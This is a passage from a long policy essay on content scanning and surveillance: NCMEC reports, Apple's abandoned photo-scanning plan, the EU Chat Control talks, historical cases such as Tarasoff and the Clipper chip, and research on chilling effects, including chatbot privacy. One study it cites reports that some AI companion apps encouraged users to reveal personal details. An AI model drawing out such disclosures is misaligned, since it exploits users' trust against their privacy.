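Many of these reports are of little use to the police. More than 10% of those that companies sent in 2025 had too little information to show where the offence took place. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. A 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues, cited by Cheon and colleagues, documented poor reports and overloaded police. But NCMEC also passed on more than 53,000 reports in 2025, only one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Without those reports, some of those children might have gone on suffering abuse.

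For child abuse material, American law already applies the same reporting duty to AI companies as to email companies, and does not require either to search for it. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had detected possible abuse material in data for training AI models. Amazon's reports gave the police nothing to act on. More than 30,000 other reports that year were about users who had tried to generate abuse images.

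### Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

A company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages on its servers. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking content on the user's device before the app encrypts and sends it. In August 2021, Apple announced such a system for photos that users were about to upload to iCloud, its online storage service.

The phone would compare a fingerprint of each photo with a list of known abuse images and attach an encrypted result to the upload. Apple could read these results only if an account had about 30 matches, and a person would check them before Apple reported the user to NCMEC. Apple would have learned nothing about most people's photos, so in this respect the plan was more private than ordinary scanning on a server.

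Hal Abelson, Bruce Schneier and 12 other computer scientists and security experts replied that October in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that such a system could search for other content as easily as for child abuse material. Users cannot tell which pictures a list of fingerprints represents, so they would not know if a government had added a protest poster. A software update could also extend the scanning from photos being uploaded to iCloud to everything on the phone. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarizes their conclusion that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

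Apple had promised to refuse any government that asked it to look for other material, and to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two countries. These were reasonable safeguards, but they depended on Apple keeping its word and on governments letting it. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. The next year, when a child-safety group pressed it to detect abuse material in iCloud, Apple answered with a slippery-slope argument against the kind of scanning it had once planned, saying that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

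Since Apple never launched the system, nobody knows whether it would have spread. But the episode shows that public opposition can stop a first step, even after a very large company has built the technology for a popular cause.

### Europe's detection orders

EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, but since 2021 a temporary exception has let companies scan them for child abuse. In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed that a court or similar authority could issue a "detection order" requiring a company to search its service for known images, new images and grooming. The orders could cover encrypted messages, which would have meant client-side scanning. Opponents called the proposal "Chat Control".

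Later drafts were narrower. In September 2024, Hungary proposed limiting the scanning duty to known material. It then chaired the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. The draft still covered encrypted services, and the Global Encryption Coalition objected to this. The July 2025 draft covered images and web links but no longer text or audio, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. Researchers opposed that version too.

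On November 26, 2025, the governments dropped detection orders from their position and backed making the exception for voluntary scanning permanent. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against Chat Control, reports that a clarification earlier that month ruled out reading the text as imposing "any detection obligations on providers". By then, three and a half years after the Commission proposed a duty to search private messages, both the Parliament and the member states had rejected it in that form. Chat Control is evidence that legislators will try to turn voluntary scanning into a duty and that they can fail.

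### Pressure without an order

Some critics think companies would still have little choice but to scan messages. Akalin and Giaretta argue in *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) that the revised text still rewards broad monitoring. It would require companies to assess the risk that people will use their services for child abuse, take steps to reduce that risk, and then assess what remains. Some risk will always remain because no software catches everything, so each assessment could support a demand for stronger measures. A company that wanted to satisfy its regulator might decide that scanning was the safest course.

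This argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives, and the rules are not yet in force. Companies could also reduce risk without scanning, for example by making it harder for strangers to contact children. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, was unsure whether Apple's existing Communication Safety features would be enough or whether Apple would have to scan more aggressively. If companies cannot tell what regulators will accept, they are likely to do too much rather than too little.

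Akalin and Giaretta also think the rules could apply to robots. The proposal covers services that enable the "direct interpersonal and interactive exchange of information", unless communication is only a minor feature. A Swedish school has used a small robot called AV1, which stands in for an absent pupil in the classroom and lets the child talk to the teacher. More than 1,600 were active in Europe in December 2021. The proposal also covers companies that store information at a user's request, so it might apply to a robot that saves a patient's video message for a caregiver.

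This reading is convincing for robots that carry conversations between people, since a video call made through a robot is still a video call. It is less convincing when someone talks to the robot itself or to a chatbot, because there is no second person to exchange information with. The rules on storage might still cover saved AI conversations.

In the paper's most alarming scenario, which is much more speculative, an old man jokes to his care robot about skipping his pills, and the robot tells his healthcare provider. The EU proposal is about child abuse, so this would require a new purpose as well as a new device. Akalin and Giaretta say they want to prevent such futures rather than predict them.

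They also claim that a company cannot detect illegal messages selectively, because it has to examine everyone's messages to find them. That is true if the company searches a whole service for unknown offenders, but not if it searches the accounts of particular suspects.

### The negotiations in December 2026

The European Parliament and the governments now disagree about whom companies should scan and whether scanning should be mandatory. According to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the governments want to let companies choose to scan all users, while the Parliament wants to make them scan suspects. The Parliament also insists on a judge's approval and would allow searches only for known material, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). For most people, the Parliament's mandatory scanning would be much less intrusive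 than the governments' voluntary scanning, because it would be limited to suspects.

The temporary exception shows how hard it can be to end monitoring that companies and governments want to keep. Legislators extended it in 2024, and it was due to expire in April 2026. In March, the Parliament was willing to extend it until August 2027 on tighter terms. Text-scanning software would have had to look for suspicious patterns without working out what a message meant, and companies could have looked for new images or grooming only after a concrete report. The governments did not agree, and on March 26 the Parliament rejected any extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026).

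Child-protection groups were appalled. In Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), a coalition of 247 organizations called large-scale detection indispensable because millions of abuse images are in circulation. Europol's director also expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations.

The exception lapsed on April 3. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning. On July 23 the governments gave final approval to a new exception, which lasts until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. The Parliament's refusal had lasted less than four months, and the four companies apparently did not change their practice in that time, so expiry dates do little to restrain companies that carry on without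 legal permission.

The new exception requires companies that scan to publish their number of hits and false positives from February 2027, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). Better figures would help both sides. *Chat control evaluation report* (Breyer) quotes the Commission's admission that it could not establish "a clear link" between companies' reports and convictions. Breyer treats this as a failure to show that mass scanning works, but it is at least as much a failure to keep records, since several governments sent incomplete data or none. Investigators may also use a report to find a child without convicting anyone.

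The permanent rules are still unsettled as of December 5, 2026. By June, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages. According to a German diplomatic cable of November 18, at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known and new abuse images, as well as grooming. On December 1, a leaked document showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

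*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators next meet on December 8. If they fail to agree, the temporary exception continues.

### How far the scanning has spread

The critics' strongest evidence is that monitoring moved from pictures towards words. American companies must now report enticement, and many European governments want to let companies search for grooming. NCMEC received 7,691 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022 and 106,069 in 2024. The matching technique also spread to terrorist propaganda. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of fingerprints for such material. They used the list mainly to remove material that users had posted, which is far less intrusive than searching private messages,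 but this use shows that the technique works for whatever someone puts on the list.

However, Congress has not added a duty to search in the 18 years since it enacted section 2258A, and neither the American nor the European rules have turned scanning for child abuse material into a general search for crime. Many private messages have also become harder to scan, and some impossible, because messaging services moved to end-to-end encryption while European politicians were arguing over how much scanning to require. Breyer cites the Commission's finding that reports concerning the EU fell by 30% in 2024, largely because of this move.

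Encryption protects AI conversations much less than it protects private messages, since the AI companies can read them. Fingerprints, which let software recognize copies of known abuse images, are not much help in finding threats. An abuse image is generally illegal whatever its sender intended, but whether a threat is serious depends on what the writer means, and a list of known threats can't settle that. Companies that look for threats in AI conversations therefore have to rely from the start on the less reliable kind of monitoring, which had error rates of 13% to 20% at Yubo.

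## Powers that stayed narrow, and what history can prove

Critics of monitoring can cite surveillance powers that grew, but their opponents have at least three counterexamples. American courts widened a therapist's duty to protect strangers, then narrowed it. The Clinton administration dropped a plan for government access to encrypted calls. A court struck down a European law on phone and internet records. These cases show that powers don't have to spread, though none of the three ended neatly.

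### The therapist's duty since *Tarasoff*

The duty arose from a case in which a call to the police failed to prevent a killing. A psychologist told campus police that a patient named Poddar was dangerous. Officers detained him briefly and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana Tarasoff. Less than two months later he stabbed her to death, according to Pharmacy Times' *Providers Have Duty to Warn About Patient Threats*. The psychologist had not warned her. California's highest court ruled in 1974 that therapists must warn people in such danger. In 1976 it replaced that rule with a duty to take reasonable care to protect them, for example by warning the victim, calling the police or hospitalizing the patient.

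Over the next twelve years, courts in some states widened the duty from protecting one threatened woman to protecting strangers, including other drivers, much as a slippery-slope argument would predict. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) describes several of the rulings. In 1980 a federal court in Nebraska extended liability to the random victims of a patient who fired a shotgun in a crowded nightclub. In 1983 a court in Washington State held a hospital psychiatrist liable for a car crash that a patient caused five days after leaving the hospital. In a 1988 Delaware case, the crash happened five and a half months after the patient's discharge and 500 miles from the hospital.

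Psychiatrists and other therapists then lobbied for limits, and by 2006, 37 states had passed statutes. Many apply only if the patient has threatened an identifiable person. All protect a therapist who breaks confidentiality in good faith to give a warning.

Soulier and colleagues examined how the duty worked in 70 appellate cases from 1985 to 2006. Defendants won 47 and plaintiffs won six, only four of them for breach of the *Tarasoff* duty. Courts sent the other 17 back for further proceedings. In seven of the defendants' wins, the patient had a history of violence toward the victim, a credible motive or both. Such facts had often led to a verdict for the plaintiff before the statutes, but the therapists won these cases because the patient had never told them of a threat against a particular person. Courts also almost always rejected a duty to the public at large.

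Disputes over the duty have continued. In 2004 a California appeals court held that a therapist could be liable after a patient's father reported the patient's threat, and psychiatrists lobbied successfully for a revised statute, in force since January 2007. In 2016 Washington State's highest court instead expanded the duty in *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, holding that a psychiatrist could owe it to foreseeable victims an outpatient had never named as targets. *The Tarasoff Rule*, a 2014 review, lists 34 states that impose a duty, 23 by statute and 11 through court decisions.

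An organized profession did most to stop the spread, because its members would have been liable. AI companies would probably lobby against liability too. But a company can also protect itself by reporting more people, especially if the law shields reports made in good faith, as the *Tarasoff* statutes do. Soulier and colleagues counted lawsuits, not warnings, so their figures can't show whether therapists now disclose more than they used to. The duty also never required therapists to search for threats, since patients tell them things in the course of treatment. Proposals to apply *Tarasoff* to AI companies would extend the duty to listeners in a very different position.

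### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip that would encrypt phone calls but leave the government a way to listen. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that the phone would start each encrypted call by sending a copy of that call's key, itself encrypted with a key known to the government. Federal agencies would store the keys needed for decryption, an arrangement called "escrow". The White House promised that police could get them only with "legal authorization", a phrase quoted by EFF, so the proposed limit resembled the one on ordinary wiretaps.

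People disagree about why the plan failed. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* credits a broad coalition of opponents and calls a flaw that Blaze found in 1994 the "final death blow". The flaw would have let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. But Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, point out that the government was still pursuing key escrow in 1997. They interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, among them former officials, campaigners and the head of an encryption company. Most thought the decisive argument came from American technology companies, led by Microsoft, which told the government that foreign customers would not buy products to which Washington held a key.

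That argument may have been weaker than it sounded. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, recalled that nobody examined it closely, and thought a version that left the keys with each customer's own government might have sold. He added, "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies." Hopes for an international system ended in 1997, when the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it.

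The memories of eleven people, recalling events from about 25 years earlier, are weak evidence for a history, and one of them, Richard George of the NSA, blamed court rulings and public anger over privacy. Still, the dates support Jarvis and Martin's account, since a decisive setback in 1994 should not have taken three years to have its effect. In the meantime, the government offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they promised to build in a way to recover keys. Eleven companies formed an alliance to develop this, and it grew to more than fifty. Some may never have meant to deliver, but industry was evidently willing to soften its resistance in return for permission to export.

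The Clipper chip was a first step that was refused, so its history can't show whether the promised limit would have held, but it gives some idea of what can happen after a refusal. In 1994 Congress passed a law requiring phone networks that the police could tap. The more public argument over Clipper overshadowed the debate on that law, according to course material from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later described secret NSA work to weaken commercial encryption, apparently beginning around 2000. Jarvis and Martin think it possible that the agency invested more in secret access because it had lost the public argument. If so, the refusal that prevented one form of surveillance also encouraged another, which had no public rules.

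### The Data Retention Directive

A 2006 EU directive, passed after bombings in Madrid and London, required phone and internet companies to keep records of whom their customers contacted, when and from where. The police could use the records to investigate serious crime. The directive did not cover what people said, but it applied to practically everyone from the start.

The EU's Court of Justice annulled the Data Retention Directive in 2014. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) explains that the court considered general retention a disproportionate interference with the rights to privacy and data protection. No EU-wide duty has replaced it. Germany has had no mandatory retention in force since 2010, and Austria, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia have no general retention duty for criminal investigations. A court can evidently use a written charter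 of rights to strike down a surveillance law that covers hundreds of millions of people.

Many governments nevertheless kept retention laws or wrote new ones, and the court later relaxed its limits. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who campaign against retention, trace the changes in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*. In 2020 the court allowed general retention of metadata while a country faces a genuine threat to its national security. It also allowed companies to keep everybody's IP addresses, which identify internet connections, to help fight serious crime. In a 2024 case about France's system for catching online copyright infringers, it accepted retention of IP addresses to fight crime in general, provided that companies keep them strictly separate from other data. France and Denmark have made national-security retention permanent in practice.

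The court that struck down the directive has since allowed retention for a wider range of crimes. This looks a lot like function creep, though it involves a much smaller set of data.

Belgium is on its third retention law, after courts annulled the first two. The latest requires "targeted" retention in particular areas, but Berthélémy and Lund say those areas cover almost the entire country. The Court of Justice is reviewing another part of the law, on retaining data to fight fraud and protect networks. In a non-binding opinion in September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court to reject several of these rules. But he also argued that general retention could be lawful if companies kept different kinds of data so separate that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's private life, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic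 communications data* (2026).

The European Commission is considering a new EU-wide law and had suggested that it might propose one by the end of June 2026. By July, González Vidal and Mildebrath described the prospects as more uncertain because at least one influential government had reservations. In a 2025 survey, fifteen governments supported rules that would also cover internet messaging services. Germany's cabinet wants internet access providers to store IP addresses for three months.

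Companies also keep some records for their own reasons, and they still have these after a court strikes down a legal duty to keep records. A 2020 study for the Commission covered ten EU countries, including Germany and Austria, and listed the time and duration of communications, and the phone's location at the start, as retained in all ten. Similarly, AI companies would still store conversations even if no law required it.

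### Which cases people remember

Suppose governments introduce 100 surveillance powers and 10 of them grow. Journalists and historians write about eight of the 10 that grew, because expansion is newsworthy, and about four of the 90 that did not. Someone who reads everything published will know of 12 powers, eight of which grew, so the rate of growth will appear to be 67% when it is actually 10%.

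This is selection bias, and it affects the reassuring cases too. *Tarasoff*, Clipper and the Data Retention Directive are famous because people fought over them. Historians may never write about an uneventful power, such as a rule letting inspectors read a taxi firm's booking records. If the fights themselves kept the famous powers in check, we can learn little from them about whether powers spread when nobody is paying attention.

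Secret programmes bias the count in the other direction. If another 15 of the 100 powers grew in secret, the real rate would be 25%. A researcher making a list in 1970 would have left out SHAMROCK, which had been running in secret for 25 years. One working in 2005 could have recorded Clipper as a clear victory for privacy, because the NSA's later work against encryption was still secret. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

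A list of cases can still disprove a claim that something never happens. SHAMROCK shows that a surveillance power can spread, and *Tarasoff* shows that courts and legislatures can pull one back. The critics' fourth premise is therefore true if it means that powers sometimes spread, but these histories can't support it if it means that they usually do.

### Whether the first step caused the second

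When the United States introduced Social Security numbers, officials promised that nobody would use them as national identity numbers, but other uses followed. Volokh cites law professor Peter Swire's explanation that once the government had paid to set up the system, it was tempting to use it for more purposes. This is plausible, but many countries built national identity systems without starting from a pension number. Knowing how much the first step contributed would require knowing what the United States would have done without it.

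This is the counterfactual problem, and it is particularly hard with surveillance because an attack or a new technology can cause both the first step and the later one. The invented figures below show how misleading this can be. Of 200 countries, half take a first step, such as monitoring AI conversations, and half refuse. Countries that suffer terrorist attacks are more likely to take the first step and more likely to adopt much broader monitoring later.

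| | Broad monitoring in countries with attacks | Broad monitoring in countries without attacks | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the first step | 30 of 75 (40%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Refused it | 10 of 25 (40%) | 6 of 75 (8%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Countries that took the first step end up with broad monitoring twice as often, but the step isn't the cause. The rate is 40% among countries with attacks and 8% among the others, whether or not they took the step. A critic who looked only at the last column would estimate that the step adds 16 percentage points of risk, when it adds none. A simple comparison could also hide a real effect if cautious countries took the first step and added good safeguards.

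France kept general retention and now uses retained IP addresses against copyright infringers. Germany went without mandatory retention for 16 years, and its cabinet now wants IP addresses stored as well. France has gone further, which supports the critics' argument, but Germany's government is moving in the same direction, perhaps because online crime is pushing both. Germany also had a retention duty until 2010, so it is not a clean example of a country that refused the first step. Two countries are too few to show how much each explanation contributes.

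### A fair test

Someone who wanted to measure how often surveillance powers spread could proceed like this:

1. List the powers before looking at what became of them. A researcher might take every law that gave officials new access to communications in Europe and the American states between 1990 and 2005, working from statute books instead of newspapers.
2. Decide in advance what counts as expansion. New purposes, new kinds of speech and new agencies should have separate scores, and so should cutbacks. Otherwise a researcher could count almost any amendment as growth.
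3. Follow every power for the same number of years. Twenty might be enough, though the Bank Secrecy Act took 22 to reach suspicious transactions, so a ten-year study would have missed that expansion.
4. Compare places that took the first step with similar places that considered it and refused, taking account of attacks, crime and technology.
5. Repeat the count as archives open and leaks appear, and give a range that allows for programmes still hidden.

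Volokh wrote in 2003 that the theory of slippery slopes "cries out for empirical research", and suggested studying cases where a slide looked plausible but never happened. None of the evidence on surveillance powers cited so far comes from such a study, though one may exist. The histories of SHAMROCK and the other powers each follow a single case, with no comparison group. The usual examples of function creep also lack a comparison group, because a case only counts as function creep if expansion occurred.

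The study of therapists by Soulier and colleagues comes closest. They searched for every relevant case in a fixed period, recorded who won, and compared states that had statutes with states that did not. But the study measured liability, and even over 21 years it found only five cases from states without a statute. Plaintiffs won one of those five cases (20%) and five of the 65 from other states (8%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

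Sorting the states was also difficult. Soulier and colleagues report a ruling that North Carolina does not recognize a psychiatrist's duty to warn third parties, while *The Tarasoff Rule* lists North Carolina among the states whose courts have indicated a duty. If researchers can disagree about whether a state recognizes this duty, they will surely disagree about whether a surveillance power has grown.

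Even a perfect list might be too short. Suppose broad monitoring follows in 15% of places that take the first step and 10% of places that refuse. That difference could easily determine whether the step is worth taking, but by the usual statistical standards, a study would need almost 700 places in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. There are only about 200 countries. If the rates were 30% and 10%, about 60 places in each group would be enough. A study of past cases could therefore detect a large added risk, but it could easily miss a smaller one that still matters.

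Researchers could start such a comparison now for AI conversations. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, and many other states have no such rule. Researchers could define in advance what counts as an expansion, such as a duty to call the police or a requirement to scan email, and check all fifty states every few years. The numbers would be small, but nobody could accuse the researchers of picking the states after seeing the results.

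## What being monitored does to speech and thought

The critics' fifth premise is that monitoring all recorded speech would do grave harm. A government that used such a system to hunt its opponents would plainly do terrible damage. Critics also say that monitoring does harm even if nobody abuses it, because it discourages people from lawful speech, reading and questions. Researchers have found this chilling effect, though it is smaller and less certain than some critics suggest.

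### How to measure what people leave unsaid

In an early account of the chilling effect, Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people who are unsure exactly what the law forbids also give up some lawful speech. The law professor Daniel Solove later broadened the account to include people who hold back because they fear embarrassment, a leak of their data, or being labeled deviant by officials. Solove's version suits AI conversations better, since someone with no fear of the police may still be too embarrassed to ask a chatbot about a rash.

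*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) reports that Schauer thought the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". They are hard to test because nobody keeps a record of the questions people decide not to ask. Researchers can ask people whether they have held back, but the answers may reflect opinions more than behaviour. In November 2013, 28% of the members who answered a survey by the American writers' organization PEN said they had censored themselves because of Edward Snowden's disclosures. Writers who cared about surveillance were presumably more likely to answer.

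Researchers can also compare people's behaviour before and after an event, or tell a randomly chosen half of a group that someone is monitoring them and see whether that half behaves differently. The second method is more convincing, but the best-known studies compare behaviour before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents.

### Terrorism articles on Wikipedia

Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism keywords on a US government watch list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after them, a drop of 19%.

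Simple averages can mislead if views were already rising or falling, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. The lines showed an immediate drop of over 30%, but the article on Hamas distorted this result. It drew about 929,000 views in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during conflicts in Gaza, compared with roughly 72,000 in an average month. Without that article, the immediate drop was 24%. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 but fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

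Penney then looked at other groups of articles.

| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, without Hamas | −24% | Yes |
| The 30 terrorism articles most likely to worry readers | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

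Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views that month, so only about 10 percentage points of the 25% drop in views of terrorism articles need a special explanation. When Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the previous month's, the drop for the 30 terrorism articles stayed at 25%, but the drop for articles on security agencies shrank from 19% to 7%. The smaller figure fits the theory better, because few people would be afraid to read about a government department.

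The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. With the Hamas article included, the long-term trend did not change significantly. Penney had good reason to leave the article out, but its 1.2 million views in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, also suggest that people will read about a terrorist organization if they are curious enough.

In April 2013, bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people, and many readers probably looked up terrorism as a result. If so, views were unusually high just before Snowden's disclosures in June, and some of the later drop was a return to normal.

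Penney also acknowledges that the data count page views rather than people, and do not show which country readers were in or whether they read about the same subjects elsewhere. To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is slightly below the midpoint of 3, though Penney treats it as a sign of chilling.

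### Google searches in eleven countries

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from a government watch list, some were chosen by a group of volunteers as embarrassing, and others were among Google's most popular searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government, or with a friend.

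After the disclosures, searches for terms rated more likely than average to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%, while other searches rose slightly. The fall was larger in the United States than abroad. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend also fell abroad, but not clearly in the United States. Perhaps foreign users no longer trusted an American company even with secrets that would not interest the NSA.

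Marthews and Tucker found no similar fall at the same time in 2012, so the season was probably not the cause. The effect remained when they controlled for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA. Few people had moved to a more private search engine, since DuckDuckGo's traffic was only 0.4% of Google's by the end of 2013. Still, those few could have contributed to the fall if they had made many of the sensitive searches.

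A more serious weakness is that many of the "sensitive" terms were not very sensitive. The watch list included "agriculture" and "symptoms", and its terms scored an average of only 1.62 out of 5 for trouble with the government. Google's data also gave only relative popularity, on a scale from 0 to 100, so the number of searches people gave up is unknown. Penney cites a different version of the study, in which the fall was 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, because sensitive searches had decreased only slightly.

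According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, searches returned to normal after a few months, but the 2015 version gives some reason to doubt this. In the United States, the estimated effect over the whole of 2013 was about as large as in a comparison of just the five weeks before and after the disclosures. If searches had recovered by autumn, the full-year estimate should have been noticeably smaller. The data stop in December 2013, so they can't show what happened later.

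Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that the disclosures put some people off lawful reading and searching. It is harder to say whether monitoring all recorded speech would have a similar effect. In 2013, people nervous about using Wikipedia could read a book or ask a friend instead. If companies also monitored messages, documents and calls, people would have fewer unmonitored alternatives, and the loss could be much larger than these studies suggest. The effect could also shrink as people got used to being monitored.

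How people react to monitoring may depend on whether it seems personal. In a later review, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) note that a driver may panic at the sight of a police car but care little about a programme that covers everyone. AI monitoring also covers everyone, but after the arrest in Florida, users know that a conversation can lead to someone's arrest.

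### What people keep from chatbots

The clearest examples of people holding back from chatbots come from interviews about reproductive health. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who had asked a chatbot about it, some living in states that ban abortion and some in states where it is legal. Fifteen had withheld information, such as their names or details of their health. One "wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage" but decided against it. Another made a separate account and used a private browser to ask about period cramps.

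Yet 15 of the 18 felt comfortable or neutral about using chatbots for reproductive health in general. Twelve of them often felt differently about abortion. In states that ban it, six participants said they would avoid asking a chatbot about abortion, mainly because of the legal risk, and two said they had asked or would ask. In the other states, five would ask and four would not. One participant had asked Gemini how much bleeding should worry her during an abortion at home. Someone too frightened to ask such a question might miss the signs of an emergency.

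These figures come from only 18 participants, so they are weak evidence about American women in general. The researchers deliberately chose some people who worried about privacy and some who did not. They also interviewed only people who had already used a chatbot for reproductive health, which excluded anyone too afraid to use one.

The participants mostly feared that the authorities would obtain their chats and use them to enforce abortion laws. The monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic have described doesn't look for evidence of abortions, but users don't know exactly what the software looks for. Even experts can be unsure. Kaleva and colleagues wrote in a paper published in April 2026 that there was "no evidence" that popular chatbots engage in proactive surveillance, though OpenAI had described its scanning in August 2025.

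Intimacy, by contrast, can make people more open. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had or used to have an AI partner. Participants became less guarded as their relationships deepened, and some of the AI partners encouraged them to reveal personal details. Some participants worried about surveillance by the platform or about other people seeing their conversations, and tried to stay anonymous. The researchers recruited participants between April and July 2025, before OpenAI's post, so the interviews probably don't reflect reactions to it.

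In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. One had talked to a chatbot at length about a father's death. A few typed instead of speaking because they thought they would say too much in a voice conversation.

People also hold back for reasons unrelated to the police. Many participants in the reproductive-health study worried that companies would sell their data to advertisers. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) reports that Reddit users worried, among other things, about their data being used for training and shared with third parties. An interviewee's admission that they withhold information is therefore weak evidence about the effect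 of monitoring for threats.

Withholding some information may also be harmless. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with a chatbot. Those who could then revise the transcript with help from AI left in less identifying information, without making their answers less useful to the researchers. Someone who leaves out their name can still get a good answer about a rash, unlike someone who never asks.

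None of these studies compared users who were told that a company monitors their chats with users who were told that it does not. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give all participants the same chatbot and the same list of sensitive subjects, show half the participants an accurate notice about scanning and referrals, and record which subjects each group raised. A realistic notice would have to be one that users actually read.

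### Why growing use doesn't settle the question

Chatbots have kept gaining users since OpenAI disclosed its scanning, which seems to count against a chilling effect. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use them, up substantially from the summer of 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. In the same survey, 71% said AI would make their personal data less secure (The Next Web, 2026), so many people evidently use chatbots despite such worries.

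This refutes the idea that monitoring drives most people away, but total use can grow while people stop asking particular questions. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot 20 questions a week, one of them sensitive. News of monitoring then leads people to drop 30% of their sensitive questions, while the number of users grows by half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Ordinary questions per week | 19,000 | 28,500 |
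| Sensitive questions per week | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Total | 20,000 | 29,550 |

Total use rises by 48% and the number of sensitive questions also goes up, yet people leave 450 questions a week unasked. This shows up only in the number of sensitive questions per user, which falls from 1 a week to 0.7. OpenAI could check its records for such a change around August 2025, as Penney did with Wikipedia, but outsiders cannot check those records.

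Many users also know too little about monitoring to fear it. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of August 2026, only 25% of people knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in such findings, and a subpoena is different from scanning. But if most users are unaware of both, the growth in use doesn't show that they accept monitoring, and monitoring has probably had little chilling effect so far. Better publicity about referrals, which many critics want, might reduce fear by making the rules clear, or increase it by telling more people that referrals happen.

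### Whether typing to a chatbot counts as thought

Some critics fear that companies or governments will end up monitoring private thought as well as speech. Human-rights law protects thought more strongly than speech. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, governments may restrict expression by law if this is necessary to protect, for example, public order or the rights of others. They may also limit how people act on a religion or belief. But the treaty allows no restriction on freedom of thought, even in a national emergency. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued in 2021 that this freedom includes not having to reveal one's thoughts and not being punished for them.

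If a chat with Claude counted as thought in this sense, the police presumably could not read it even with a warrant. Calling AI conversations "thought" may be good rhetoric, but it would give them more protection than most critics, including Hannaford, want.

The law professor Neil Richards offers a more flexible idea, "intellectual privacy", which Penney summarizes as the freedom to read, think and communicate privately that people need to govern themselves in a democracy. It covers the searches and half-formed questions through which someone reaches an opinion, as well as the opinion itself. Richards concedes that it can be hard to decide whether a particular chilling effect is substantial.

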